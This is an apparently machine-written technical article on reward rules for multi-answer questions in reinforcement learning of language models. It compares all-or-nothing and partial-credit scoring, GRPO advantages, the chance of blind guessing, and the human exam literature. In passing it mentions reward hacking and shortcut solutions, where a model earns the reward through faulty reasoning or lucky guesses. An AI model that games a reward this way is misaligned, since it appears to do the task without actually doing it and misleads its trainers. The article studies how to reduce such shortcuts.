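# All-or-nothing rewards for multi-answer questions in reinforcement learning

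## Multi-answer questions, automatic rewards and shortcuts

A multi-answer question has a fixed list of options, one or more of which are correct, and the solver must pick every correct one without knowing how many there are. Exam boards set such questions, and developers of large language models use them to test models and to train them by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 for exactly the correct set of options and 0 for anything else, while partial credit gives something for an answer that is only partly right. The choice of reward affects what the model learns, which may not be the reasoning that the question's author had in mind.

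Take this question as an example. Which of these numbers are prime?

- A. 21
- B. 23
- C. 27
- D. 29
- E. 33

The correct set, written G, is {B, D}, because 3 divides 21, 27 and 33. The incorrect options A, C and E are the distractors. If P stands for the set that a model chooses, the all-or-nothing rule is:

reward = 1 if P = G, and 0 otherwise

A model that chooses {B, D} gets a reward of 1. A model that chooses {B} gets 0, even though 23 is prime. The reward is also 0 for {B, D, E} and for {A, C, E}, which is wrong about all five options. A partial-credit rule would give {B} some reward, though the amount varies a good deal between rules.

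### A rule from human exams

All-or-nothing scoring comes from exams for people. Some questions on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, let candidates select several choices. Under the instructions in ETS's *Sample Questions on the Shorter GRE General Test* (2023), a candidate who misses a correct choice or adds a wrong one gets no credit. In one sample question, a company's Department X has more than twice as many employees as Department Y, and the average salary is $25,000 in X and $35,000 in Y. The candidate must mark which of seven amounts could be the average salary for the whole company. If X had exactly twice as many employees, the average would be about $28,333. Because X has more than that, the average must be lower, so the correct choices are $26,000 and $28,000. A candidate who does the algebra correctly but carelessly marks $29,000 as well gets the same score as one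 who leaves the question blank.

Teachers can set the same rule in Moodle, a widely used program for running online courses. According to Moodle's documentation page *All or nothing multiple choice question type*, the rule suits subjects such as surgery, prescribing and bridge design, where one missing or wrong item can be disastrous, but would be too harsh for a young pupil asked to pick five little-known African cities out of ten. The documentation also warns that students may complain, because many expect half the points for half the correct choices. Other exam software offers several scoring rules. UWM's *Respondus Exam Manager*, a help page from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, lists both "All Points or None" and "Right Less Wrong".

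These reasons apply to grading people and do not settle how to train a model. Unlike an exam score, which measures what a candidate can already do, a training reward changes the model, so the designer also has to consider what the model learns from a score of zero. *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the multi-answer format from standardized tests to train a model to answer questions about videos, but replaced the usual all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit.

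### Rewards from a checking program

For some years the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models was to collect human judgements of their responses, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a program that checks the final answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how a family of open language models was trained. In *Tulu 3*, the reward is a fixed amount if the program can verify the answer and zero if it cannot.

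Multi-answer questions fit this scheme easily. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a few letters; the program finds the letters, turns them into the set P, and compares P with the stored set G. In *Asking like Socrates* (2025), a paper on models that interpret remote-sensing images, the program discards the reasoning, takes the last line that contains free-standing option letters, and treats the answer as invalid if it finds none. (That project then pays partial credit, but the extraction would be the same under either rule.)

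The approach became prominent with DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not score the content of the reasoning because it suspected that reasoning patterns set by people might limit what the model could discover. It had also found that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

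### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to each question. GRPO adjusts those probabilities in five steps.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one question, with enough randomness that they differ. DeepSeek used 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.
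2. The checking program gives each response its reward.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so that a response which did better than its group has a positive number and one which did worse has a negative number.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This gives the response's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The larger the advantage, the harder the push.

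For response i with reward rᵢ, steps 3 and 4 amount to:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, in both the reasoning and the answer. PPO, an older method, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead. It also limits how far the policy moves by clipping the size of each change and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

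Suppose the policy answers the prime-number question eight times and chooses {B, D}, {B, D}, {B}, {B}, {D}, {B, C, D}, {A, B} and {C, E}. The all-or-nothing rule gives the two {B, D} answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to the same size as the six negative ones. {B}, which includes one of the two correct options and no wrong ones, gets the same advantage as {C, E}, which includes only wrong ones.

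When rewards take only two values, the formula simplifies to √(wrong/right) for each success and −√(right/wrong) for each failure, where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of responses of each kind (Wang, Basu and colleagues, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, 2026). With six wrong and two right, that gives √3 and −√(1/3), as before. Rarer successes get larger advantages. A lone success among 16 responses has an advantage of about 3.87, while a success in a group that is half right has an advantage of 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called DrGRPO omits the division, which would give the eight responses above advantages of 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each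 failure.

The general formula doesn't require rewards of 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives an example of four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, whose advantages are 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91. Training makes the half-right response less likely because its reward of 0.5 is below the group's average of 0.625. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero, so the comparison doesn't make any of them more or less likely.

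### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose one of the eight responses ruled out 21 by claiming that no prime ends in 1, and 33 by claiming that no prime repeats a digit. Both claims are false, because 11 is prime. That left 23, 27 and 29, and the response picked 23 and 29 without any calculation. This guess happened to give the correct answer, {B, D}, so the response earned the full reward.

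This is a shortcut solution, a way of earning the reward without the reasoning that the question's author meant to require. The reward it earned is a spurious reward, meaning a reward for a response that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. The second term follows *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which defines the probability of a spurious reward as the probability that the reasoning is wrong, times the probability of a right answer given wrong reasoning. If half of the policy's responses used the false rules about primes, and a third of those answered {B, D}, then one response in six would earn a spurious reward. Guo and colleagues wrote the definition for questions with a single correct option, but it also applies to multi-answer questions if "right answer" means P = G.

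They name two shortcuts: random guessing, which works because there are few possible answers, and elimination, which works when the distractors are weak enough to discard without understanding the question. The bad response above used some of each. But elimination can also be sound reasoning, as when a model rules out 21, 27 and 33 because they are divisible by 3.

The checking program cannot distinguish these cases because its output depends only on P and G. If the other successful response tested each number for divisors, both successes still have the same P, so both earn 1 and have an advantage of 1.73. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO in general gives equal weight to a lucky success and a reasoned one in the same group. Since the advantage applies to every token, training raises the probability of the sentence "no prime ends in 1" as well as the final answer. Meanwhile, a response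 that tested all five numbers but made a mistake on 27 and chose {B, C, D} has an advantage of −0.58, which applies to its correct steps too.

Over many questions the reward still favours sound reasoning, because testing for divisors reaches the correct set far more often than false rules and luck do. The problem is worst on questions that are too hard for the policy. If no response in a group of eight contains sound reasoning and one is correct by luck, that response gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, and there is no soundly reasoned correct response to reinforce as well. Schumann and Riezler (2025) found in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* that correct responses are most likely to rest on bad reasoning when nearly all the others in their group are wrong.

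They also give a real case, in which a model was asked where a photograph of a railway station was taken and correctly chose Amsterdam from four options. It cited a sign reading "Munsters", which it said was the name of a local landmark. A second language model, which Schumann and Riezler used to judge the reasoning, marked this as an invention. Correct answers with reasoning that the judge rejected were also common in their mathematics tests. When Llama 3 1B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered questions from AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, the judge accepted its reasoning only 47% of the time. This was before any reinforcement learning, and each problem had a single correct option, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the rate on multi-answer questions, where a blind guess is usually less likely to succeed.

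### One name, several meanings

Terminology varies across the papers. Dang and colleagues use "multi-choice" for questions that may have several correct options (their example has the correct set {B, D}), while Wang and colleagues use it for questions with exactly one. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) contrasts "single-choice" with "multiple-choice", whose answers can contain several letters, as they can in *Asking like Socrates*. Guo and colleagues, and Schumann and Riezler, use "multiple-choice" for questions with one correct option. The clearest label is probably "select all that apply", from *SATA-BENCH* (2025), although the prompts in that benchmark specify that more than one option is correct, which rules out single-option answers from the start.

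*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses "multi-answer RL" for a different task, in which a model lists several candidate answers to one uncertain question. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "multi-answer" in much the same way.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) use "spurious reward" in a second sense, to mean a training signal that is itself unsound, such as a reward given at random or for a deliberately wrong answer. Guo and colleagues use the term for cases where the program marks the answer correctly but never checks the reasoning, which is faulty.

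## The scoring rules and the answers each one favours

A model can miss a correct option, choose a wrong one, or do both, and the partial-credit rules in use differ mainly in how they score these errors. In the formulas below, |P| is the number of options the model chose, |G| is the number of correct options, and N is the number of options in the question.

### The formulas

The strictest rule is all-or-nothing, which pays only when P = G. Dang and colleagues trained one version of their video model with it, for comparison with a rule of their own, proportional subset credit:

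reward = |P| / |G| if P contains no wrong options, and 0 otherwise

A model that finds one of two correct options earns 0.5, and one that finds three of four earns 0.75, but a single wrong option reduces the reward to 0. Dang and colleagues took the idea from a reward for locating events in videos, which measures how much the predicted stretch of time overlaps the true one. The analogy is loose, because a predicted stretch that runs slightly too long still earns most of the overlap reward, while adding one wrong option to the answer loses the whole reward.

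Flat subset credit pays the same amount for every incomplete answer. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, trained small image-reading models on yes/no questions, then on choice questions, then on open-ended ones. For choice questions with several correct options, their rule was:

reward = 1 if P = G, 0.2 if P contains some of the correct options and nothing else, and 0 otherwise

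Under this rule, finding three of four correct options gets no more reward than finding one. The 0.2 reward encourages the model to identify correct options, and the larger reward of 1 encourages it to find all of them.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, used a penalised rule to train language models on questions with four options:

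reward = 1 if P = G, −0.5 if P is incomplete but contains no wrong options, and −1 otherwise

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Adding 1 and then halving turns the penalised rule's rewards of 1, −0.5 and −1 into 1, 0.25 and 0, so on its own the rule gives the same advantages as flat subset credit of 0.25. The scale matters once there is a second reward. Li and colleagues add 1 or −1 for the format of the response, and the penalised rule gives correctness twice as much weight relative to format as a 0-to-1 rule would.

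Per-option credit counts every option as a separate decision. *Asking like Socrates* applies it to questions about satellite and aerial images, in which the model has to say which of 11 to 14 question-and-answer pairs match the picture (for example, "How many ships are in the image? 3"). The formula is:

reward = 1 − (number of options judged wrongly) / N

One scoring rule gives as much credit for leaving out a wrong option as for choosing a correct one. *Asking like Socrates* uses this rule because a model facing many options often cannot get the whole set right, and training might collapse without some credit for near misses.

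Two other rules measure the overlap between the sets. Writing |P ∩ G| for the number of correct options that the model chose, and |P ∪ G| for the number of options that are in P, in G or in both, they are:

F1 = 2 × |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

Jaccard = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Deng and colleagues used Jaccard as a reward in their open-ended stage, where the model lists the object categories in an image. Li and colleagues used F1 to evaluate their models but did not train on it. For any single question, F1 and Jaccard rank answers in the same order, because F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. F1 is higher than Jaccard whenever the answer is partly right.

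### Scores for the prime-number question

In the earlier example, the correct set is {B, D} out of five options. The rules score five possible answers as follows.

| Rule | {B} | {B, D} | {B, C, D} | All five | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional subset credit | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat subset credit (0.2) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised rule | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
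| Per-option credit | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0 |

Choosing nothing scores 0.6 under per-option credit, because three of the five options are wrong and the model has left out all three. A model that correctly chooses 23 as prime but also chooses 21 and 27 scores only 0.4. F1 has the opposite weakness, since choosing all five options scores 0.57, not far below the 0.67 for choosing only B. Choosing all five would score higher if more of the options were correct.

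The rules also differ on whether missing 29 or adding 27 is worse. All three rules that give credit to subsets score {B}, which misses 29, above {B, C, D}, which adds 27. F1 and Jaccard rank {B, C, D} higher, and per-option credit scores the two answers equally.

An empty answer scores −0.5 if Li and colleagues' formula is read literally, because an empty set contains no wrong options. A model that chooses nothing therefore scores higher than one that chooses {B, C, D}. Deng and colleagues avoid this by giving the 0.2 only if the model chooses at least one option.

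Online courses offer gentler and harsher versions of per-option credit. *Award Partial Credit*, a help page for the widely used course platform Open edX, describes the ordinary version, "every decision counts", and another that scores "by halves". On a question with five options, scoring by halves gives half the points for one error, a quarter for two, and none for three. {B} and {B, C, D} would each earn 0.5, the empty answer 0.25, and all five options 0.

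### What an unsure solver should choose

A solver who knows the correct set should choose it under all of these rules. When the solver is unsure, the rules favour different answers. This matters for training because reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards the answers with the highest average reward.

Suppose a solver gives 23 (option B) a probability of 0.95 of being prime, 29 (option D) a probability of 0.6, and each of the other three numbers 0.1. Suppose also that the options are independent, so learning whether one number is prime would not change the probabilities for the others.

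Under all-or-nothing, the expected reward of an answer is simply the probability that it is the correct set. To find it, multiply the probability that each chosen option is correct by the probability that each omitted option is wrong:

{B, D}: 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.416

{B}: 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.277

The two products differ only in the factor for D, which is 0.6 if the solver includes it and 0.4 if not. When the options are independent, the solver does best by including every option that is more likely than not to be correct.

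Proportional subset credit takes a little more work, because the reward depends on how many options are correct in total. Let Y be the number of correct options among A, C and E. It is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.729, 0.243, 0.027 and 0.001. The answer {B} earns 1/|G| if B is correct and nothing otherwise, so the next step is the average of 1/|G|, given that B is correct:

- If D is wrong, |G| = 1 + Y, and the average is 0.729 + 0.243/2 + 0.027/3 + 0.001/4 = 0.8598.
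- If D is correct, |G| = 2 + Y, and the average is 0.729/2 + 0.243/3 + 0.027/4 + 0.001/5 = 0.4525.

Weighting these by the probabilities for D, and multiplying by the probability that B is correct, gives the expected reward for {B}:

0.95 × (0.4 × 0.8598 + 0.6 × 0.4525) = 0.585

The answer {B, D} earns 2/|G|, but only if both options are correct, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57:

0.57 × 2 × 0.4525 = 0.516

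So the solver earns more by leaving out 29, even though 29 is probably prime, because adding it risks the half credit or more that {B} already secures.

A simpler case shows how strong this caution is. Suppose the solver is certain about every option except D, which has probability p of being correct, and B is the only other correct option. Choosing {B} scores 1 if D is wrong and 0.5 if D is correct, or 1 − p/2 on average. Choosing {B, D} scores p on average, so adding D raises the expected score only if p is above 2/3. If the solver were certain of three correct options instead of one, the threshold would rise to 4/5, because leaving out a correct D would still score 0.75. With a flat subset credit of 0.2, the threshold is 5/9 in both cases, much closer to the 1/2 threshold under all-or-nothing scoring.

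The next table gives the expected rewards for the original probabilities under all the rules.

| Rule | {B} | {B, D} | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.277 | 0.416 | {B, D} |
| Proportional subset credit | 0.585 | 0.516 | {B} |
| Flat subset credit (0.2) | 0.412 | 0.446 | {B, D} |
| Penalised rule | −0.109 | −0.092 | {B, D} |
| Per-option credit | 0.810 | 0.850 | {B, D} |
| F1 | 0.696 | 0.791 | {B, D} |
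| Jaccard | 0.585 | 0.701 | {B, D} |

(Independence leaves a 1.5% chance that none of the options is correct, which a multi-answer question rules out. Removing that possibility changes the figures slightly but not the favoured answers.)

Proportional subset credit is the only rule here that favours the shorter answer. Jaccard gives {B} the same expected reward, 0.585, but it also gives {B, D} partial credit when only one of the two is correct, so adding D is less risky. Under the penalised rule, the two answers have nearly equal expected rewards. These calculations assume a solver that knows the exact probabilities and always picks the best answer, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained policy learns to leave out probable options.

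### When the options are linked

The options in a question are often not independent. For example, the question "Which of these numbers are not divisible by 3?" might have the options 241, 242 and 243. Exactly one of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 3, so exactly two options are correct. A solver who knows this but has not done the division gives each option a 2/3 probability of being correct.

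Under per-option credit, the best answer is all three numbers, even though the solver has enough information to rule it out. That answer is always right about two numbers and wrong about one, which earns 0.67, while choosing two numbers earns 0.56 on average. Under all-or-nothing scoring, choosing all three always earns 0, and the best answer is any two of the numbers, which has a 1/3 chance of earning 1.

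If the question is instead "Which of these numbers are divisible by 3?", each option has a 1/3 probability of being correct. Per-option credit favours choosing none (expected score 0.67, against 0.56 for choosing one), F1 favours choosing all three (0.5, against 0.33 for one), and all-or-nothing favours choosing one. The correct answer is always a single number, so of these three rules, only all-or-nothing favours an answer that could be exactly right.

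Statisticians have studied this difference in multi-label classification, the task of attaching several labels to one item, such as the topics of a news story. They call the all-or-nothing error rate "subset 0/1 loss" and the per-option error rate "Hamming loss". Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, explain that all-or-nothing favours the most probable whole set, while per-option scoring favours the set of every option that is more likely than not to belong. In their three-label example, per-option scoring favours attaching all the labels and all-or-nothing favours attaching none. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) adds that the options' individual probabilities are always enough to find the best answer under per-option scoring, but are enough under all-or-nothing only if the options are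 independent.

The difference also appears in practice. *MLCBART* (2026) compares methods that predict all labels together with methods that predict each label separately. The joint methods did better on exact matches, but the separate ones generally made fewer errors per label. All of these were conventional classifiers, not language models trained with rewards, so the result supports the theory but doesn't show how large the effect would be in RLVR.

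F1 is not a safe substitute for all-or-nothing scoring either. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) shows that a predictor that chooses the best answer for exact match can score far below the best achievable F1. The gap is smaller in the question about divisibility by 3, where choosing one number earns an average F1 of 0.33 and the best achievable is 0.5.

Hüllermeier and colleagues criticise both extremes. Hamming loss is often close to zero because most labels do not apply to most items, so a classifier that attaches no labels can be hard to beat. Subset 0/1 loss is usually high when there are many labels, and it ignores near misses. They propose a family of rules in between, which give weight to getting a whole group of labels right together as well as to getting single labels right.

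For instance, a rule could reward the share of *pairs* of options in which the model judges both correctly. Five options make ten pairs. A model that judges four options correctly gets six pairs right and earns 0.6, where per-option credit would give 0.8. For the prime-number question, the empty answer would earn 0.3 instead of 0.6, and choosing everything would earn 0.1 instead of 0.4. Using groups larger than pairs moves the rule closer to all-or-nothing.

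### Findings from exams for people

Researchers who study human testing have compared many of these rules, usually by scoring the same answers in several ways. Doğan and Karakaya (2025), in *The Comparison of Methods in Multiple Response Item Type Scoring*, tested eighth-grade pupils in Turkey, 263 in mathematics and 277 in Turkish. They then scored the answers with eight rules, including three of those above.

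| Rule | Mean score, mathematics | Mean score, Turkish | Reliability, mathematics | Reliability, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Proportional subset credit | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Per-option credit | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Reliability here means how consistently a test's questions separate stronger pupils from weaker ones, with 1 as the maximum. All-or-nothing had the lowest reliability of the eight rules in both subjects, but Doğan and Karakaya found no statistically significant difference and concluded that none of the rules can be called good or bad on the basis of reliability. That conclusion may be too strong, because they used a significance test designed for two separate groups, although the scores came from the same pupils. A test for matched scores would have been more likely to detect a real difference. Doğan and Karakaya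 recommend per-option credit for finding gaps in pupils' knowledge, and stricter rules, including all-or-nothing and proportional subset credit, for large exams that select candidates.

The choice of rule can also decide who passes. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, collected 41 scoring rules and applied all but one of them to old exam answers from dental students in Göttingen. On questions where students had to mark each of five or six statements as true or false, the mean score was 0.512 under all-or-nothing and 0.861 under per-option credit. The pass mark in Göttingen is 60% whatever the mix of questions, so on an exam made up of such questions, the same answers would average below the pass mark under all-or-nothing and far above it under per-option credit.

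Kanzow and colleagues also looked for accidental hints in the wording, such as a correct statement that is longer than the rest or a wrong one containing "never" or "always". Half of the true/false questions had at least one. Hints gave less of an advantage under all-or-nothing than under many of the alternatives. Under all-or-nothing, the odds of scoring at least 0.6 on a question were 2.3 times as high if it contained a hint, compared with 5.4 times under several of the partial-credit rules and nearly 7 times under two others.

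Examiners are wary of negative marks. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of rules for questions with one correct option, warns that the law in some countries, such as Germany, may not allow them. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found that none of the schools that responded used them, though the schools had no common rule for questions with several correct options. Some evidence suggests that penalties also make scores less reliable. In *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, the reliability of students' scores on two tests was 0.73 and 0.77 with a penalty for wrong answers, and 0.80 and 0.82 without one. This evidence is of little use for judging the penalised rule in Li and colleagues' training, because a student can avoid a penalty by leaving a question blank for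 zero marks, but a model under that rule has no zero-scoring answer.

The main argument for partial credit is that it measures knowledge more finely. ATI's *The Enhanced Multiple-Response Item* (2018), an article from a company that prepares students for the American nursing licence exam, quotes a Dr. Dickison on a proposed question type with as many as 22 options. One candidate picks seven options and another picks eight, and each gets six right. Dickison argues that the first candidate must score higher. Right-or-wrong scoring and subset credit would both give the two candidates zero, because each chose a wrong option. Per-option credit, F1 and Jaccard would all separate them.

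Simulations give the argument some support. In *An Option-Based Partial Credit Item Response Model*, a weighted form of per-option credit tracked the true ability of simulated test-takers more closely than the other scores considered. The ability of simulated test-takers is known exactly, but they follow the model's assumptions, and real candidates may not.

Examiners have not settled on a standard rule for partly correct answers. *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items* proposes combining data on students' answers with the judgement of experts, who decide which combinations of options deserve partial credit. An expert could then give credit for a combination that reflects a sensible partial understanding, and none for a nonsensical combination with the same number of errors. Using experts this way is practical for an exam of thirty questions, but much less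 so for a training set of several thousand.

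## What a lucky guess earns under each rule

A policy that cannot solve a question can still earn a reward by guessing. Its chance of doing so depends on the number of possible answers, and the scoring rule determines the size of the reward.

### The chance of a blind hit

On a single-answer question with n options, a random guess is right with probability 1/n. On a multi-answer question, each option can be selected or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. At least one option is correct, which rules out the empty set, so a random guess among the remaining sets is right with probability 1/(2ⁿ − 1). With four options, the chance is 25% on a single-answer question and 1/15, or about 6.7%, on a multi-answer one.

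The chance is higher if the question states how many options are correct. If k of the n options are correct, the guesser chooses among C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) possible sets. In the prime-number question, a solver told that two of the five numbers are prime has ten pairs to choose from, so the chance of guessing the right pair is 10%, the same as on a single-answer question with ten options.

| Options | One correct option | Unknown number correct | Two correct, and the solver knows this |
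|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Some exams disclose the number of correct options. One of the two question types Kanzow and colleagues studied displays it on screen, and the software stops students from marking more options than that. The hint in the *SATA-BENCH* prompts that more than one option is correct helps less. On a four-option question, it rules out the four single-option sets among the 15 possible answers and raises the chance of guessing the correct set at random to 9.1%.

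A policy could also learn during training how many options are usually correct. If 60% of the four-option questions in a training set had two correct options, a policy that always guessed a random pair would be right 10% of the time (0.6 × 1/6). If all 15 possible sets of correct options were equally common, only 40% of the questions would have two correct options, and guessing pairs would be right 6.7% of the time, the same as guessing any set at random.

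A blind guess is sometimes right even when a question has no options to choose from. Wang and colleagues found that always answering "2" would be right on 2.69% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of about 7,500 open-ended mathematics problems. A blind guess on a five-option multi-answer question is right only slightly more often, 3.2% of the time.

### Earned and spurious rewards

Blind guessing is only one way to get a right answer from wrong reasoning. Guo and colleagues split the probability of a reward into an earned part, from right answers that follow sound reasoning, and the spurious part defined earlier. The spurious part depends on how often wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. For a single-answer question with n options, they model this chance as:

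P(right answer | wrong reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, between 0 and 1. The other quantity, s, is the model's systematic preference for the correct option despite its faulty reasoning, for instance because the distractors look implausible. To adapt the formula to a multi-answer question, replace n with the number of possible sets:

P(right answer | wrong reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/(2ⁿ − 1)

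Suppose λ is 0.5, s is 0.4 and there are four options. The single-answer formula gives 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325, and the multi-answer formula gives 0.2 + 0.033 = 0.233. The random-guessing term shrinks by almost three quarters, but the total falls by only 28%. If λ were 0.1, the total would fall by less than 5%.

This calculation keeps s at 0.4. In practice s may well fall too, because a faulty rule has to be right about every option to produce the exact set, but the format doesn't guarantee that s will fall. If all the correct options in a question were longer than the distractors, a policy that chose the long options would get the exact set every time, however many possible sets there were. Random guessing also seems to be only part of the problem. In Guo and colleagues' measurements on single-answer questions, going from two options to ten cut the chance of guessing correctly at random to a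 fifth, but the rate of spurious rewards fell only from 24.1% to 9.5%.

### A guesser and a solver compared

Reducing the reward for guessing is meant to make solving more rewarding by comparison. A solver who judges each of four options correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, earns an average of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 under the all-or-nothing rule, which requires all four judgements to be right. A blind guesser earns an average of 0.067.

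The next table compares the two under the other rules, for a question with two correct options. The first row is for a single-answer question with four options, which the solver gets right 90% of the time.

| Question or rule | Guesser | Solver | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer question | 0.250 | 0.900 | 3.6 | 0.650 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.067 | 0.656 | 9.8 | 0.589 |
| Flat subset credit (0.2) | 0.093 | 0.685 | 7.3 | 0.592 |
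| Proportional subset credit | 0.133 | 0.729 | 5.5 | 0.596 |
| Jaccard | 0.378 | 0.842 | 2.2 | 0.464 |
| F1 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 1.8 | 0.399 |
| Per-option credit | 0.500 | 0.900 | 1.8 | 0.400 |

All-or-nothing rewards guessing least relative to solving. If half of a policy's responses were blind guesses and half came from the solver, the guesses would account for 9% of the total reward under all-or-nothing, 22% on the single-answer question and 36% under per-option credit.

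The gap is the average reward a policy gains by switching from guessing to solving. It is slightly smaller under all-or-nothing than for the single-answer question, because a solver who gets one option wrong also earns nothing. The two kinds of subset credit have almost the same gap as all-or-nothing, and per-option credit has a much smaller one.

The single-answer question separates guessers from solvers better here partly because of how the comparison defines the solver. Picking the best of four options is a different task from judging each one. If the solver judged each option separately with 90% accuracy, and chose at random when it accepted several options or none, it would get the single-answer question right about 79% of the time. The gap between solver and guesser would then be 0.54, smaller than under all-or-nothing. Which type of question separates them better therefore depends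 on what the solver can do.

Adding options does not always help either. With ten options, the all-or-nothing ratio rises above 350, but the expected reward of a solver with 90% accuracy per option falls to 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and the gap between solver and guesser narrows to 0.348. That solver's gap is widest at four options, while the gap for a solver with 99% accuracy is slightly wider at ten options than at four.

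Under proportional subset credit, the guesser's average reward depends on how many options are correct. With two correct out of four, either correct option alone earns 0.5 and the pair earns 1, so the average over the 15 sets is 2/15, or 0.133. With three correct, the average doubles to 0.267. With all four correct, it is 0.533, since there are no wrong options to choose.

Real solvers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who understands the topic tends to get all the options right, while someone who doesn't tends to get several wrong. The Göttingen dental exams allow a rough check. Students judged 86.1% of the statements in the true/false questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, they would have answered 47% of questions perfectly with five statements each and 41% with six, but they answered 51% perfectly. For solvers like these, multiplying the average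 accuracies makes all-or-nothing look a little harsher than it is.

### Lucky hits in a GRPO group

Suppose all eight responses in a GRPO group are blind guesses. On a four-option single-answer question, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. On a four-option multi-answer question with all-or-nothing rewards, the chance is 1 − (14/15)⁸, or 42%. In the other 58% of groups, no response earns a reward, so every advantage is zero.

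The only success in eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.65, as given earlier. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, starts from a standard deviation calculated by dividing by seven instead of eight. Training code that keeps this version would give the same success an advantage of 2.47.

A single-answer group has two lucky hits on average, so each hit often gets a smaller advantage than a lone hit would. Across all possible outcomes of the eight guesses, a lucky hit's advantage averages 1.52 on the single-answer question and 2.26 under all-or-nothing. Lucky hits are nearly four times rarer under all-or-nothing, but training reinforces each one about one and a half times as strongly.

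The sum of the positive advantages in each group shows the combined effect. A corollary in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), a paper that proposes changes to GRPO, implies that this sum equals the number of responses times the standard deviation of their rewards. For eight blind guesses, it averages 3.04 on the single-answer question and 1.21 under all-or-nothing. All-or-nothing therefore reduces lucky hits by 73% but their total advantage by only 60%, because GRPO's scaling cancels part of the benefit.

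Most groups will also contain some responses that reason correctly. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the share of successes that come from reasoning. If the policy reasons its way to the answer with probability p, and otherwise guesses among m equally likely answers, the share is:

p / (p + (1 − p)/m)

With p = 0.1, reasoning accounts for 31% of the successes on the single-answer question, which has four possible answers, and 62.5% on the multi-answer question, which has 15. Getting a whole set right is usually harder than finding one option, so p would probably be lower on the multi-answer question. If it were 0.05, the share would be 44%, still higher than on the single-answer question.

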